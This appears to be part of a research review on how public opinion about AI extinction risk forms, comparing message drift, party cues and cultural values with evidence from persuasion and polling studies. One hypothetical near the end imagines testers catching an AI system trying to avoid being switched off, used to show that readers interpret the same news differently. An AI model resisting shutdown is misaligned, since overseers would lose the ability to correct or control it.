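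Elaboration did not predict stability in that analysis, but Conner and colleagues measured it by asking people how much thought they had given the matter, which people may not judge well. An earlier study by Haugtvedt and Petty used a more direct measure and found that attitudes based on more thought lasted longer. In *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, Luttrell, Petty and Briñol say that earlier evidence was mixed on whether certainty predicts the stability of political opinions.

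An opinion can also be stable because nobody has challenged it, so stability is only indirect evidence of resistance to persuasion. Visser and Krosnick, in *Development of Attitude Strength Over the Life Cycle*, come closer to testing resistance. In three studies they found that young and old adults were easier to persuade than middle-aged ones. In three more, the importance people attached to their attitudes, their certainty and their sense of how much they knew all peaked in middle age. This suggests that these properties protect an attitude from change, although middle-aged people also differ from others in many other ways.

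The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed shows a similar pattern for knowledge of AI risk. Of the 32 people who had already heard a great deal about it, 75% gave the same estimate after the event as before. So did eight of the ten self-described experts, and the other two lowered theirs. Most newcomers raised their estimates, although newcomers had started at about the same level as everyone else and so had no more room to rise. But the newcomers' confidence also rose, by an average of 0.8 on a five-point scale. Supporters of the message view would expect that confidence to fade along with the higher estimates. If it lasted, an event of about an hour would have given people a fairly strong attitude.

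### When the latest message wins

The most direct test of the message view is *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman. Most persuasion experiments measure opinion once, right after people hear an argument. Chong and Druckman ran two experiments that followed people over time, one of them about the Patriot Act, the American law that expanded surveillance after the September 11 attacks. Some participants received arguments for and against at the same time. Others received one side first and the other days or weeks later.

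When people heard the opposing arguments together, the effects roughly cancelled out. When they heard them at different times, most ended up closer to the side they had heard last. The later argument had more influence because the effect of the earlier one had faded, so this advantage should also be temporary.

The exceptions were people who judged the arguments as they read them. In their Patriot Act experiment, Chong and Druckman asked some participants to rate how much each statement raised or lowered their support for the law, and others to rate how "dynamic" each statement's language was. Those who rated the effect on their support tended to keep the opinion they had formed, even after reading the other side. Those who rated the language drifted toward the latest message. Both groups read the same arguments about the same law, so how people read about an issue affects whether they drift,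 as does how new the issue is.

Two other experiments suggest that few people read in the more careful way unprompted. In Chong and Druckman's experiment on urban growth, strong arguments changed opinions, but most of the change had disappeared 21 days later. It lasted only among the small number of participants who scored highest on a test of how much they like thinking hard. In Mitchell's experiment, participants learned one new policy position of a fictitious candidate each week, and their weekly ratings mostly reflected the latest position. They kept a running tally of earlier positions but made little use of it, which weakens the "online" objection to Zaller's model.

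A larger difficulty is that participants in these experiments don't choose what they read. In *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) let participants choose their own information about health care policy over time. The first message dominated and people rejected later ones, the reverse of the earlier result. One possible reason is that someone who has heard one side can keep choosing articles that agree with it. Chong and Druckman's *Counter-Framing Effects* similarly found that people who were motivated to form strong opinions tended to defend their first position against later arguments.

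Whether opinions on AI extinction risk drift may therefore depend on how people come across the subject. Someone who catches a headline about it is much like a participant in Chong and Druckman's 2010 experiments. Someone who seeks out podcasts about AI doom is more like a participant in the health care experiment, and may settle early on whatever they heard first. Far more people probably come across the subject in passing, so public opinion as a whole could drift while a much smaller group becomes fixed in its views.

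### How quickly persuasion fades

*How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013), which Zaller coauthored, measured how long the effects of messages last outside the laboratory, using television advertising in the 2000 presidential election. It combined about 12,000 telephone interviews, spread over the two months before the vote, with records of the advertisements in the 75 largest media markets. Because different people were interviewed each day, the study could compare voters who had just seen a burst of advertising with voters who had seen one weeks before.

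An ad that ran on the day of the interview had 38 times as much effect on voting preferences as an ad from the previous six weeks. As a check, the researchers looked at the 7% of people who never watched television news and found no effect on them. They estimated the half-life of an ad's effect at about four days, with a range of two to eleven days depending on the type of curve they fitted. Between 5% and 10% of the effect remained after six weeks.

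Hill and colleagues then looked at the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, using a survey of 3,002 people in five states. Persuasion in these races had a half-life of only one or two days, and almost none remained after five. But its immediate effect was larger than in the presidential election. A candidate who ran two ads a day per household against an opponent's one gained about 2.5 percentage points that day, compared with 0.5 in the presidential race. Hill and colleagues think people care less about lower-level races and so rely on whatever is fresh in their minds, which makes their opinions easy to move but the effects short-lived. If they are right, opinion on AI extinction should behave more like opinion on House candidates than on presidential candidates.

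Short-lived opinions can still affect votes. Using county election returns from 2000, Hill and colleagues found that an ad aired the day before the vote had about 28 times as much effect on votes as an earlier ad. So even if a scare about AI faded within two weeks, it could decide a vote held in the first week.

Persuasive effects often fade outside elections too, although the rate varies. In *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, 2,588 people received either one or three messages about climate change. A week later, 83% of the effect survived among those who had received three messages, compared with 32% among those who had received one. After eight weeks the difference had gone, and only 6% to 8% of people were still persuaded. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with an AI system moved people's attitudes by 12.9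 points and conversations with human persuaders moved them by 7.3, but by the follow-up these effects had shrunk to 1.9 and 0.4. The drop in support for the Iraq war after reports of American casualties faded more slowly, with a half-life of about 30 days by Hill and colleagues' reading of another study.

Hill and colleagues conclude, however, that a steady flow of messages can sustain a short-term effect for as long as the flow continues. They simulated a presidential campaign in which one side kept up the two-to-one advantage for six weeks, and estimated that this side would gain 2.9 points on Election Day. About half of the gain came from the last week, and the rest was what remained from the previous five.

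### What this implies for AI extinction risk

If weakly held opinions follow the latest message, concern about AI extinction should jump after an accident or a prominent warning and then fall most of the way back. If a news story raised concern by five points and the effect faded as fast as the effects of presidential advertising do, a quarter to half a point would remain after six weeks. If concern stayed high for months, the explanation would have to be constant coverage or something other than drift.

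If this view is right, a message about AI should also move supporters of different parties in the same direction by similar amounts. But that pattern would not show that their opinions are weak. The climate messages had similar effects on supporters of both parties and caused no backlash, although Americans have argued along party lines about climate change for decades. It would be better evidence of weak opinions if the effects faded and people often changed their answers.

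Answers should also be sensitive to wording, as they were when Rethink Priorities asked for a percentage instead of offering verbal options. But the wording of a message may matter less than the wording of a question. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 815 people in the United States before and after they read about AI. Of these, 718 read neutral articles on chatbots or recommendation systems that either described the systems in human terms or avoided doing so. For instance, one version mentioned "how they think", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Which version people read made little or no difference to their views on questions such as whether humans might lose control of AI.

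The other 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic harm from AI, and their views shifted substantially. Zaller's model can explain the contrast. The warnings gave people new reasons to worry, but a more human-sounding description of the same facts added none. However, Hou and colleagues questioned people right after they finished reading, so their results can't show whether the shift lasted.

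### How drifting opinions can still divide

Even if everyone's opinion follows the latest message, groups that hear different messages will hold different opinions. Suppose every Blue and Green supporter hears one message about AI each week and is worried that week only if the message is a warning. If warnings make up 70% of the messages that reach Blue supporters and 40% of those that reach Green supporters, then 70% of Blue supporters and 40% of Green supporters will be worried in any given week.

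A pollster would report a 30-point gap, which looks like a deep division, even though a Blue supporter asked in two different weeks would give the same answer only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and a Green supporter 52% of the time. Nobody in the example has rejected an argument, and the gap would reverse within a week if the two parties' supporters swapped news sources.

So the claim that no lasting division will form depends on people in different parties hearing roughly the same things. Where they don't, the steady flow of messages that Hill and colleagues describe could keep a gap open for years. That gap would matter as much in an election as one based on conviction. It would be easier to close, but only if someone changed what people hear.

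Party cues are a more serious problem for the message view. People with few considerations and no commitment are as poorly equipped to resist a cue from their party as they are to resist an argument. Weak opinions on AI are therefore a reason to expect drift only while party cues are scarce, and cues can spread quickly. Converse pointed to the 1960 presidential election, when five words, "The Democratic candidate is Catholic", were enough to connect religion to the vote. Almost the whole electorate learned this soon after the Democrats nominated John F. Kennedy, and it affected even the least politically sophisticated Protestants and Catholics.

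The review *Attitude Strength* describes evidence that people sometimes act more extremely when something threatens a weakly held attitude, to restore their sense of certainty. Someone unsure about AI might therefore become more combative after an opponent mocks their party's position, without learning anything more about the risk.

In Converse's interviews, party loyalty was much steadier than opinion on any policy question. If people came to see worry about AI extinction as their party's position, they could base their answers on party loyalty each time. Their answers would then stop drifting, even if they learned nothing more about AI.

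## The view that party cues divide people who hold weak opinions

Supporters of the party-cue view agree with supporters of the message view that most people have thought very little about AI extinction. But they expect opinion to divide along party lines, because people can adopt their party's position out of loyalty as soon as they learn what it is.

In Zaller's model, weak opinions should be the easiest to sort by party. A cue can itself act as a consideration, such as "people I trust are worried about this". Suppose Blue leaders warn about AI extinction, Green leaders call the danger hype, and every supporter accepts one cue from their own side. Under Zaller's formula, Blue supporters who started with one consideration on each side have a 2/3 chance of giving a worried answer, and similar Green supporters have a 1/3 chance, a gap of 33 points. Among people who started with twenty considerations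 on each side, the gap is about two points.

A party cue is also easier to remember than most arguments because it is short, and any mention of the party can bring it back to mind after people have forgotten the details of an argument. Unlike most arguments, it prompts people to resist later arguments from the other side, so it could stop the drift that the message view predicts.

On the party-cue view, the first people to divide along party lines should be those who follow politics closely but know little about AI. Someone who watches political news every evening may have only two or three considerations about AI, and will hear their party's position early, with almost nothing to weigh against it. People who pay little attention to politics tend not to hear cues, and in Zaller's polarization pattern the least aware supporters of the two parties don't divide at all.

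A study of five cases, summarized by the political science site PoliSciData, found that political messages led people to change opinions that were not yet settled to fit their existing commitments. Settled attitudes such as partisanship mostly did not change, and the messages only led people to rely on them more.

### Cohen's welfare experiment

The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, in *Party Over Policy* (2003), came close to showing that a party cue can replace thought altogether. He recruited firmly liberal and firmly conservative college students who felt strongly about welfare. He told them he was studying memory and gave them a made-up newspaper report about a state welfare proposal. Some read about a program as generous as any in the country, which paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and added medical insurance, food stamps and two years of college tuition. Others read about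 a very harsh program, which paid $250 a month with a lifetime limit of 18 months. Cohen also varied which party backed the proposal. In one version 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported it, and in the other the percentages were reversed.

On a seven-point scale, liberals gave the proposal an average of 5.46 when Democrats supported it and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it. Conservatives gave it 5.49 when Republicans supported it and 2.69 when they didn't. Whether the program was generous or harsh made no overall difference to either group. However, students liked a proposal better when it went against its backers' reputation, which Cohen hadn't predicted. With Republican support, the generous program scored 4.94 and the harsh one 3.70.

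The students didn't think they had followed their party. When asked what had shaped their view, they rated their own philosophy of government at 5.88 out of 7 and the details of the proposal at 5.71, but the beliefs of the typical Democrat or Republican at only 3.25. In a later study in the same series, Cohen found that the party's position influenced people by changing what they assumed about the policy's details and the values it served. Similarly, people could follow their party on a law requiring licenses for powerful AI systems while feeling that their reasons were their own. Blue supporters who hear that their party supports the law might picture an inspector stopping a dangerous machine, while Green supporters who hear that their party opposes it might picture an official closing down a small company.

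The experiment is limited evidence about AI. Cohen analyzed only 72 students' answers, and parties rarely split as sharply as 95% against 10%. The reports also quoted politicians explaining their positions, so the students got some arguments along with the cue. A Republican supporter of the program, for example, assured readers that it would not undermine "a basic work ethic". The students held strong opinions about welfare but had none about this particular proposal, so the experiment shows that party can override even firm values when a specific question is new. It doesn't directly show that people with weaker opinions follow their party more.

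Cohen thought a group's influence depends on two conditions. The issue must be ambiguous enough for people to interpret it in more than one way, as AI extinction easily is, and people must see the group as a relevant guide to that kind of question. Cohen's example of a choice where party is irrelevant is buying kitchenware. Someone who thinks of AI extinction as a question for computer scientists may also see a party's opinion on it as irrelevant, at least until politicians have argued about it for a while.

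### Shortcut or loyalty

Researchers explain why people follow party cues in two main ways. On the shortcut account, people use a party's position as information about a policy. A Green supporter trusts the party because it usually wants what she wants, so if it opposes a law on AI, she infers that she would probably dislike the law's effects. On the loyalty account, the party is part of her identity. She takes its side to remain a good member of the group and to defend it against rival parties, and she looks for reasons afterwards.

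Both accounts predict that she will oppose the law after hearing the cue, so comparing people who hear a cue with people who don't can't show which account is right. Experimenters have to change something else as well and see whether that weakens the cue's effect.

| What changes | If the cue is a shortcut | If the cue is a matter of loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| She also reads what the law would do | The cue matters less | The cue matters about as much |
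| She thinks harder about the question | The cue matters less | The cue matters as much, or more |
| She hears that lobbyists shaped the party's position | The cue matters less, unless she has another reason to trust it | She dismisses the allegation and follows the party |

*Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) addresses the first two rows. In two large experiments with American adults, policy information weakened the influence of party cues, but getting people to think harder did not. This half fits the shortcut account, since it is consistent with the idea that people follow their party because they lack facts, but not with the idea that they do so because they are lazy. Information could also weaken cues for a reason closer to loyalty. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), McKay and his colleague note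 that some people might search policy details for new signals of what their social group would want.

In three survey experiments reported in *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* (2021), Joshua Robison had 5,053 American partisans read news stories about a proposal to move air traffic control to a private nonprofit organization or about changes to state taxes. Learning that their own party was in favor and the other party against raised support for the policy by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. When the story also alleged that lobbying or donations lay behind the party's position, the effect fell by about half.

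This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the loyalty account, which predicts that partisans would dismiss the allegation. But the shortcut account doesn't fully explain the result either. If people use a party only as a guide to which policies suit them, lobbying by a friendly group should do little to reduce their support. Yet Republicans followed their party less when companies had lobbied it, and Democrats followed theirs less when labor unions had. Robison therefore prefers the explanation that people cooperate with their leaders but watch for signs that those leaders are serving themselves. Participants who read the allegation supported the policy less, even though they expected nearly as much good from it as those who didn't.

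But in Robison's fourth experiment, which he ran in September 2020 with the same materials as an earlier one, the cue raised support by 12 points without the allegation and 10 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. He suspects the presidential campaign had made people keener to defend their side, which would mean party loyalty has more influence close to an election. When he combined all four experiments, the allegation still halved the cue's effect. So a party's position on AI extinction risk may influence voters less if they think AI companies paid for it, though perhaps only when no big election is near.

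Most cue experiments measure support for a policy, but a question about whether AI could end humanity measures what people expect to happen. Robison's data also cover expectations. In the 2020 experiment, the cue raised expectations of good results from the tax changes by 6 points, half its effect on support. In the largest of the earlier experiments, expectations rose by 4 points. Cues can therefore change predictions, though they seem to change support more.

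### Voters who follow their leaders

All of these experiments showed people cues they might never have encountered otherwise. Gabriel Lenz, in *Follow the Leader?* (2012), looked for the same effect in real politics, where it is harder to identify because voters may follow politicians or choose those they already agree with. If people worried about AI vote Blue after Blue leaders warn about it, they may have chosen Blue for its position, or they may have been Blue voters who became worried because their leaders were.

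Interviewing the same people before and after they learn the leaders' positions can show whether they choose a party for its position or adopt the position of the party they already prefer. Suppose interviewers ask voters in January how worried they are about AI and which party they prefer, the parties announce their positions in March, and the interviewers repeat the questions in October. If voters choose a party for its position, those who were worried in January should have moved toward the party that warned about AI. If they adopt their party's position, those who preferred that party in January should have become more worried.

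Lenz used interviews of this kind from periods of upheaval, including campaigns, wars, and economic booms and busts. He found that voters rarely moved to the politician who agreed with them, even on a policy that had become very prominent. More often they picked a politician first and then adopted that politician's views. His earlier article, *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming* (2009), reanalyzed four cases in which researchers believed that campaigns or news coverage had led voters to give an issue more weight. Lenz concluded that voters had instead learned where the candidates stood and changed their opinions to match.

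According to *Voters' choices based on performance, not policy* (2012), a news report on the book, voters chose politicians mostly for their performance in office, even when they disagreed with the politicians' policies. A party could therefore spread its view of AI extinction risk among people who had chosen it because the economy was growing.

This is better evidence for the party-cue view than Cohen's experiment in one respect, because the leaders, positions and voters were all real. But it lacks random assignment. People who like a politician also share friends, news sources and values with that politician's other supporters, and any of these could have changed their minds at the same time. The timing helps to rule that out, because if party cues cause the change, it should come when people learn the politician's position. To look for this pattern in opinions about AI, a pollster would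 have to ask people where they think the parties stand, as well as what they think themselves.

### Smaller effects in realistic settings

Rasmus Skytte's *The effect of real-news party cues* (2025) tested 70 real articles about political proposals, each with and without its party cues, on representative samples totaling 12,177 Americans. The cues had mostly modest effects on opinion. Skytte points out that real articles contain more information about the policy than experimenters' texts usually do, and that their cues are subtler and more ambiguous.

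The comparison may understate parties' influence, however. On familiar subjects, many readers already know roughly where the parties stand, even when an article doesn't name them. On a subject where the parties had only just taken positions, fewer readers would know in advance, so naming a party would tell more of them something new. Effects on attitudes to AI extinction risk could then be larger than those Skytte measured.

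Information can sometimes compete with party cues. Cheryl Boudreau and Scott MacKenzie ran survey experiments on ballot initiatives during a real election, which PoliSciData's *Party Cues Don't Blind Voters* summarizes. People often moved away from their party's position when the policy details gave them strong reasons to. Chong and Mullinix (2019), in *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues*, found that cues have less influence when people can readily recognize a policy as liberal or conservative. Cues would therefore have more influence on AI extinction risk, since someone new to the subject would struggle to say whether fear of it is liberal or conservative.

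Alexandra Guisinger and Elizabeth Saunders found that on foreign policy issues where the public had not already divided by party, the information in a leader's message mattered more than the leader's party. This seems to conflict with the claim that people divide by party most easily on new issues. Both can be true if opinion on AI follows the course Zaller described for Vietnam, with supporters of both parties moving together until their leaders publicly disagree.

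The other important limit on party cues is how long their influence lasts. In *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a survey experiment*, Tappin and Hewitt told some Americans where Barack Obama and Donald Trump stood on five issues, including foreign aid, state sales taxes on online purchases and whether Congress should audit the Federal Reserve. These participants moved 0.27 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) toward their own side's leader, compared with people who weren't told. About half of that effect, 0.13, remained at a follow-up survey. The cue's influence at the follow-up was at least as large among participants who had given no opinion in the first survey, and so had no earlier answer to repeat for the sake of consistency.

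These effects are much smaller than Cohen's. Opinion differed by 2.3 points among his liberals and 2.8 among his conservatives, but those figures compare a party in favor with a party against. If the two cues had equal and opposite effects, each moved opinion by about 1.2 to 1.4 points compared with no cue. Tappin and Hewitt's effect would be about half a point on a seven-point scale, even if the standard deviation were two points, which is on the high side.

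Small shifts in opinion can still produce a wide party gap, because the two sides move in opposite directions. Suppose 45% of both Blue and Green supporters are worried about AI extinction, and opinions within each party follow a bell curve. Blue leaders then warn about the risk, Green leaders dismiss it, and supporters respond to their own leaders as much as Tappin and Hewitt's participants did.

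| | Blue worried | Green worried | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cues | 45% | 45% | none |
| Right after them | 56% | 35% | 21 points |
| At the follow-up | 50% | 40% | 10 points |

A ten-point gap from a single exposure would stand out in a poll, and parties usually repeat their positions. But nobody in this example holds a firm opinion, since about half of the cue's effect has faded by the follow-up. The gap might shrink if the leaders stopped talking about the issue, whereas the party-cue view usually predicts a lasting division. For the division to last without reminders, people would have to find other reasons to hold the party's position, as Cohen's students seemed to do within a single sitting.

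### Experiments on AI

No experiment appears to have tested the party-cue view on AI extinction risk, by attaching a party's or politician's name to a claim that AI could or couldn't end humanity. The closest experiments concern jobs, bias and regulation.

*How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) has the most suitable design. Mitts and Raviv first analyzed American news coverage of AI and the cues prominent figures gave the public about it. They then ran a preregistered experiment within a representative national survey. They randomly varied the content of a message and, separately, who delivered it, so they could distinguish the effect of an argument from the effect of its source on support for regulating AI. The messages covered racial bias in automated decisions, the automation of jobs, and the social effects of language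 models. Americans already divide by party over racial bias and, to some extent, over protecting workers, so the size of a source's effect on those themes might not carry over to extinction, where people have fewer existing positions.

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested political messages without naming a party. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Most participants read a statement about automation and AI from a fictitious politician who promised new jobs, warned of job losses or mentioned both. A control group read nothing. The warning raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6.

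The statements mostly swayed people who had disagreed with them. The optimistic one swayed pessimists, and the warning raised concern about job losses mainly among optimists, so opinions came closer together. Political ideology made no significant difference. Both the party-cue view and the message view predict this when a politician has no party label, but the follow-up favors the message view's account of weak opinions, because Battiston and colleagues found no remaining effect on policy preferences when they questioned 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later. The survey can't show what would have happened if the same words had come from a Democrat in one version and a Republican in the other.

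Party cues on AI were rare when Battiston and colleagues ran their survey. They found that AI had little prominence in party platforms or parties' social media posts in Europe or the United States. It can therefore be hard to establish the origin of party differences on AI that appear in interviews and surveys. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of Germans and Americans, found that supporters of the German Greens and the Democratic Party were more likely than other parties' supporters to want AI systems moderated for safety and bias. The study interprets this as supporters taking cues from their leaders, whose rhetoric has a similar slant. But the survey included no experiment, and people who care about safety and bias may have come to support those parties for that reason.

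When a poll quotes famous people, the answers can reflect the speakers' names as well as their words. In the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 60% of American voters agreed with a statement by Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment, and 44% agreed with the Republican senator Josh Hawley that AI works against working people and enriches an elite. They agreed least with the investor Marc Andreessen. To measure the effect of the names, a pollster would have to give a random part of the sample the same words without a name.

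In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed American legislators and followed particular AI bills. They found that AI regulation, even the more controversial kinds, had broad support in both parties in the early years, which they attribute partly to the absence of established party cues. That support could be fragile for the reasons Cohen gives, since legislators without a settled position can adopt whichever one their leaders choose.

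A gap can open between two parties' supporters even when only one party's leaders speak. In *Party cues in the news*, Merkley and Stecula connect Republican skepticism about climate change with a backlash against cues from Democratic politicians. If only Blue leaders warned about AI extinction, their supporters would have a reason to worry, and Green supporters who disliked those leaders would have a reason to doubt the warning, even if no one on their own side had commented on it.

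## The view that values divide people on a new risk before parties take sides

On the message and party-cue views, people who know little about AI extinction are open to whoever reaches them first, but supporters of the values view think people can already lean one way on a risk that is new to them. Someone who has always distrusted big companies will easily believe that one of them is building something dangerous, while someone who thinks officials use scares to control business will doubt it. Their answers should also stay fairly steady, because each can reach the same opinion again from the same values, even after forgetting the arguments.

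### Cultural cognition

The best-developed version of this view is the theory of cultural cognition. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, the Yale law professor Dan Kahan traces it to Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that people's beliefs about dangers reflect and reinforce their ideas of how society should be organized. Kahan's team measures those ideas on two scales. One runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism and includes questions such as whether the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights. The other runs from individualism to communitarianism and includes questions such as whether the government interferes too much in people's lives. Everyone has a position on both scales, so a person can be, for example, a hierarchical individualist or an egalitarian communitarian.

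On this view, people find it easier to believe that behavior they admire is good for society and behavior they look down on is dangerous than the reverse. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, apply this to warnings about technology. Individualists resist warnings because accepting them would justify restricting free markets, which they like. Hierarchs resist them because they see them as attacks on the people in charge. Egalitarians accept warnings readily because they already resent industry as a source of inequality, and communitarians do so because they see it as a symbol of selfishness. Most people lack the time and expertise to check technical claims, so they tend to believe the ones that suit them, without noticing.

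Loyalty to a group can strengthen the habit. One person's belief about AI has almost no effect on whether AI causes a catastrophe, but disagreeing with all her friends about it could hurt her standing with them. This pressure can't start a division over a new risk, though, because her friends don't have a shared opinion yet. At that stage the theory relies on people seeing for themselves how a danger bears on their values, and Zaller doubted that most people could.

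### The nanotechnology experiment

Kahan and colleagues tested the theory on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials on the scale of atoms and molecules. Polls had found that few Americans knew about it but that those who did mostly liked it. Some researchers inferred that support would grow as knowledge spread. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008), the published version of the study, calls this idea the "familiarity hypothesis".

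In December 2006, 1,862 American adults took an online survey, which the researchers weighted to represent the country. About 1,500 of them read only a short, neutral description of nanotechnology. In this group, 53% had heard nothing about it before and 28% had heard just a little. The other 350 or so also read two paragraphs, in random order. One covered possible benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing, faster computers and new treatments for disease, and the other covered possible risks, such as harm from breathing in the materials and invisible monitoring devices. Neither paragraph mentioned a party or a politician.

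Everyone then said whether the risks or the benefits would be greater. On the scale below, 1 means the risks greatly outweigh the benefits and 4 means the benefits greatly outweigh the risks.

| Group | Description only | With benefits and risks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |
| Hierarchs | 2.64 | 2.72 | +0.08 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 | −0.09 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 | +0.11 |
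| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 | −0.16 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Conservatives | 2.66 | 2.71 | +0.05 |
| Liberals | 2.78 | 2.62 | −0.16 |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 | +0.08 |
| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 | −0.04 |

The information did not change the national average, but it moved people with different values in opposite directions. Among those who read only the description, egalitarian communitarians were slightly more favorable toward nanotechnology than hierarchical individualists. Among those who also read about benefits and risks, egalitarian communitarians were 0.24 points less favorable. Most of this change came from the individualism scale, since hierarchical communitarians shifted toward seeing nanotechnology as risky by as much as egalitarian communitarians did. Republicans and Democrats were level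 among those who read only the description and 0.12 points apart among those who read the added information, a difference that was not statistically significant.

This is the best evidence that people can divide over a new risk without a party cue, and they did so after reading only two short paragraphs. It also suggests that an early poll could miss a later division, because values made little difference until people had information to interpret.

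The effect was small, however. The 0.24 gap is 8% of the scale's range, and the four combined types averaged fewer than 90 people each in the group that got the information. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which make significance easier to reach because they count a difference only in the predicted direction. Even so, the split between hierarchs and egalitarians was significant only at a lenient 10% threshold. Everyone also answered immediately after reading, so the experiment can't show whether the division lasted.

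The result also need not conflict with Coppock's finding that an argument moves most people in the same direction. Participants read two paragraphs with arguments on both sides, so individualists and communitarians could move apart just by giving the paragraphs slightly different weight.

The experiment was stronger evidence against the familiarity hypothesis. Among people who had read only the description, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the familiar group was also less worried about gun ownership, mad cow disease and gay marriage, which knowing about nanotechnology can't have caused. Kahan and colleagues concluded that something else, including individualistic values, led people both to learn about nanotechnology and to like it. Likewise, people who already know a great deal about AI extinction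 risk may have sought out that knowledge because of their values, so their opinions are a poor guide to what everyone else will think after hearing the same arguments.

Kahan and colleagues expected a wider split outside the laboratory, where people choose what they read. John Gastil, one of the researchers, said in the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Survey Finds Emotional Reactions to Nanotechnology* that attitudes "may divide along the same lines that nuclear power or climate change have". Attitudes didn't divide that way, at least not enough to make nanotechnology a political fight. The team had written that this division was not inevitable, and a 2014 national survey of 1,800 people, reported in *Sources of Ordinary Science Knowledge—and Ignorance*, found that some risks divided Americans by political outlook while others did not. Values may incline people toward one side, but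 the example of nanotechnology suggests that this doesn't become a lasting division unless something keeps their attention on the subject.

### How a first opinion colors later facts

A small lean could still matter if it affects how people interpret what they learn next. In 2011 James Druckman and Toby Bolsen reported experiments on opinions about genetically modified food and a nanotechnology product, carbon nanotubes. Facts influenced people no more than background factors such as their values did, and adding facts to an argument made it little more persuasive. Once people had formed a clear first opinion, they rated facts that agreed with it as stronger and tended to read neutral facts as support for it. Earlier experiments had found similar behavior on old, bitterly disputed issues.

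Suppose a newspaper reports that testers caught an AI system trying to avoid being switched off. A reader who is already worried may take this as proof that AI systems are dangerous, while a reader who isn't may take it as proof that the testing works. Each then has one more reason for the view they already held. If AI news affects people this way, the time to prevent a division is before they form a first opinion, and many Americans probably already have one.

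But Druckman and Bolsen's findings are also consistent with a first opinion that comes from whichever article a person happened to see first, as in the health care experiment, where the first message dominated. People would then become fixed in their views, but each camp would contain a mix of individualists and communitarians. The values view holds only if values shape the first opinion, and the small shifts in the nanotechnology experiment are modest evidence that they do.

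### Are values just ideology?

Critics of cultural cognition say its scales measure political ideology under another name. Its questions about equal rights and government interference do sound political, and liberals and conservatives moved apart in the nanotechnology experiment much as egalitarians and hierarchs did.

Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2011), replied that nobody has to choose between worldviews and ideology. It treats both, along with region and religion, as imperfect signs of an underlying disposition that researchers can't observe directly. Worldviews and ideology also overlap only loosely. According to the group, the average hierarchical individualist is an independent who leans Republican and is "only slightly conservative".

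The reply saves the theory but makes it harder to test, because if ideology is a sign of the same disposition, then finding that ideology predicts concern about AI would support cultural cognition too. Still, values and party overlap only loosely, which matters for reading polls. Suppose that 60% of Blue supporters and 40% of Green supporters are communitarians, and that 60% of communitarians and 40% of individualists worry about AI extinction, whichever party they support. Then 52% of Blue supporters and 48% of Green supporters will be worried. The 20-point gap between communitarians and individualists would appear as a four-point gap between parties, and a pollster who asked only about party might conclude that the public was united.

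In a survey of 3,524 American adults in May 2021, values helped explain attitudes to AI beyond what politics and demographics explained. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, measured individualism, egalitarianism, general aversion to risk and skepticism about technology. Their full statistical model explained 26% of the variation in whether people thought AI would benefit society, compared with 11% when they removed the links from these four values but kept political orientation, age, education and income. But part of that improvement is close to true by definition, because one statement used to measure skepticism about technology was "I feel uncomfortable about new technologies", and people who agree with that will naturally be less keen on AI.

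Attempts to replicate the theory have had mixed results. *Truth over identity?* (2022) tested it on beliefs about climate change with data from 23 countries and reported that it only "weakly replicates". Weak results abroad may partly reflect Kahan's scales, which his team designed for Americans and which work less well elsewhere.

Other attempts concern "motivated numeracy", Kahan's related finding that people misread a table of numbers when the correct reading goes against their politics, and that those who are good with numbers divide most. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 746 Western Europeans with data about immigration policy. People did misread the numbers in line with their worldviews, but those who were good with numbers were not more polarized. Another pair of researchers said they had failed to reproduce the effect,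 but the Cultural Cognition Project (2017) questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. All of these tests involve either issues that were already contentious or a different claim from the one that matters here, so they lower confidence in the theory generally but don't settle whether balanced information divides people over a risk they have barely heard of.

### Which values might matter for AI extinction

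A person's values could push them either way on AI extinction risk. Communitarians and egalitarians who distrust business might be expected to believe that AI companies are risking everyone's lives. But the chief executives of those companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so the same distrust could lead them to dismiss the warning as advertising. Individualists have a reason to reject a warning that invites regulation, but they also have a reason to take it seriously, because losing control to machines would threaten individual freedom.

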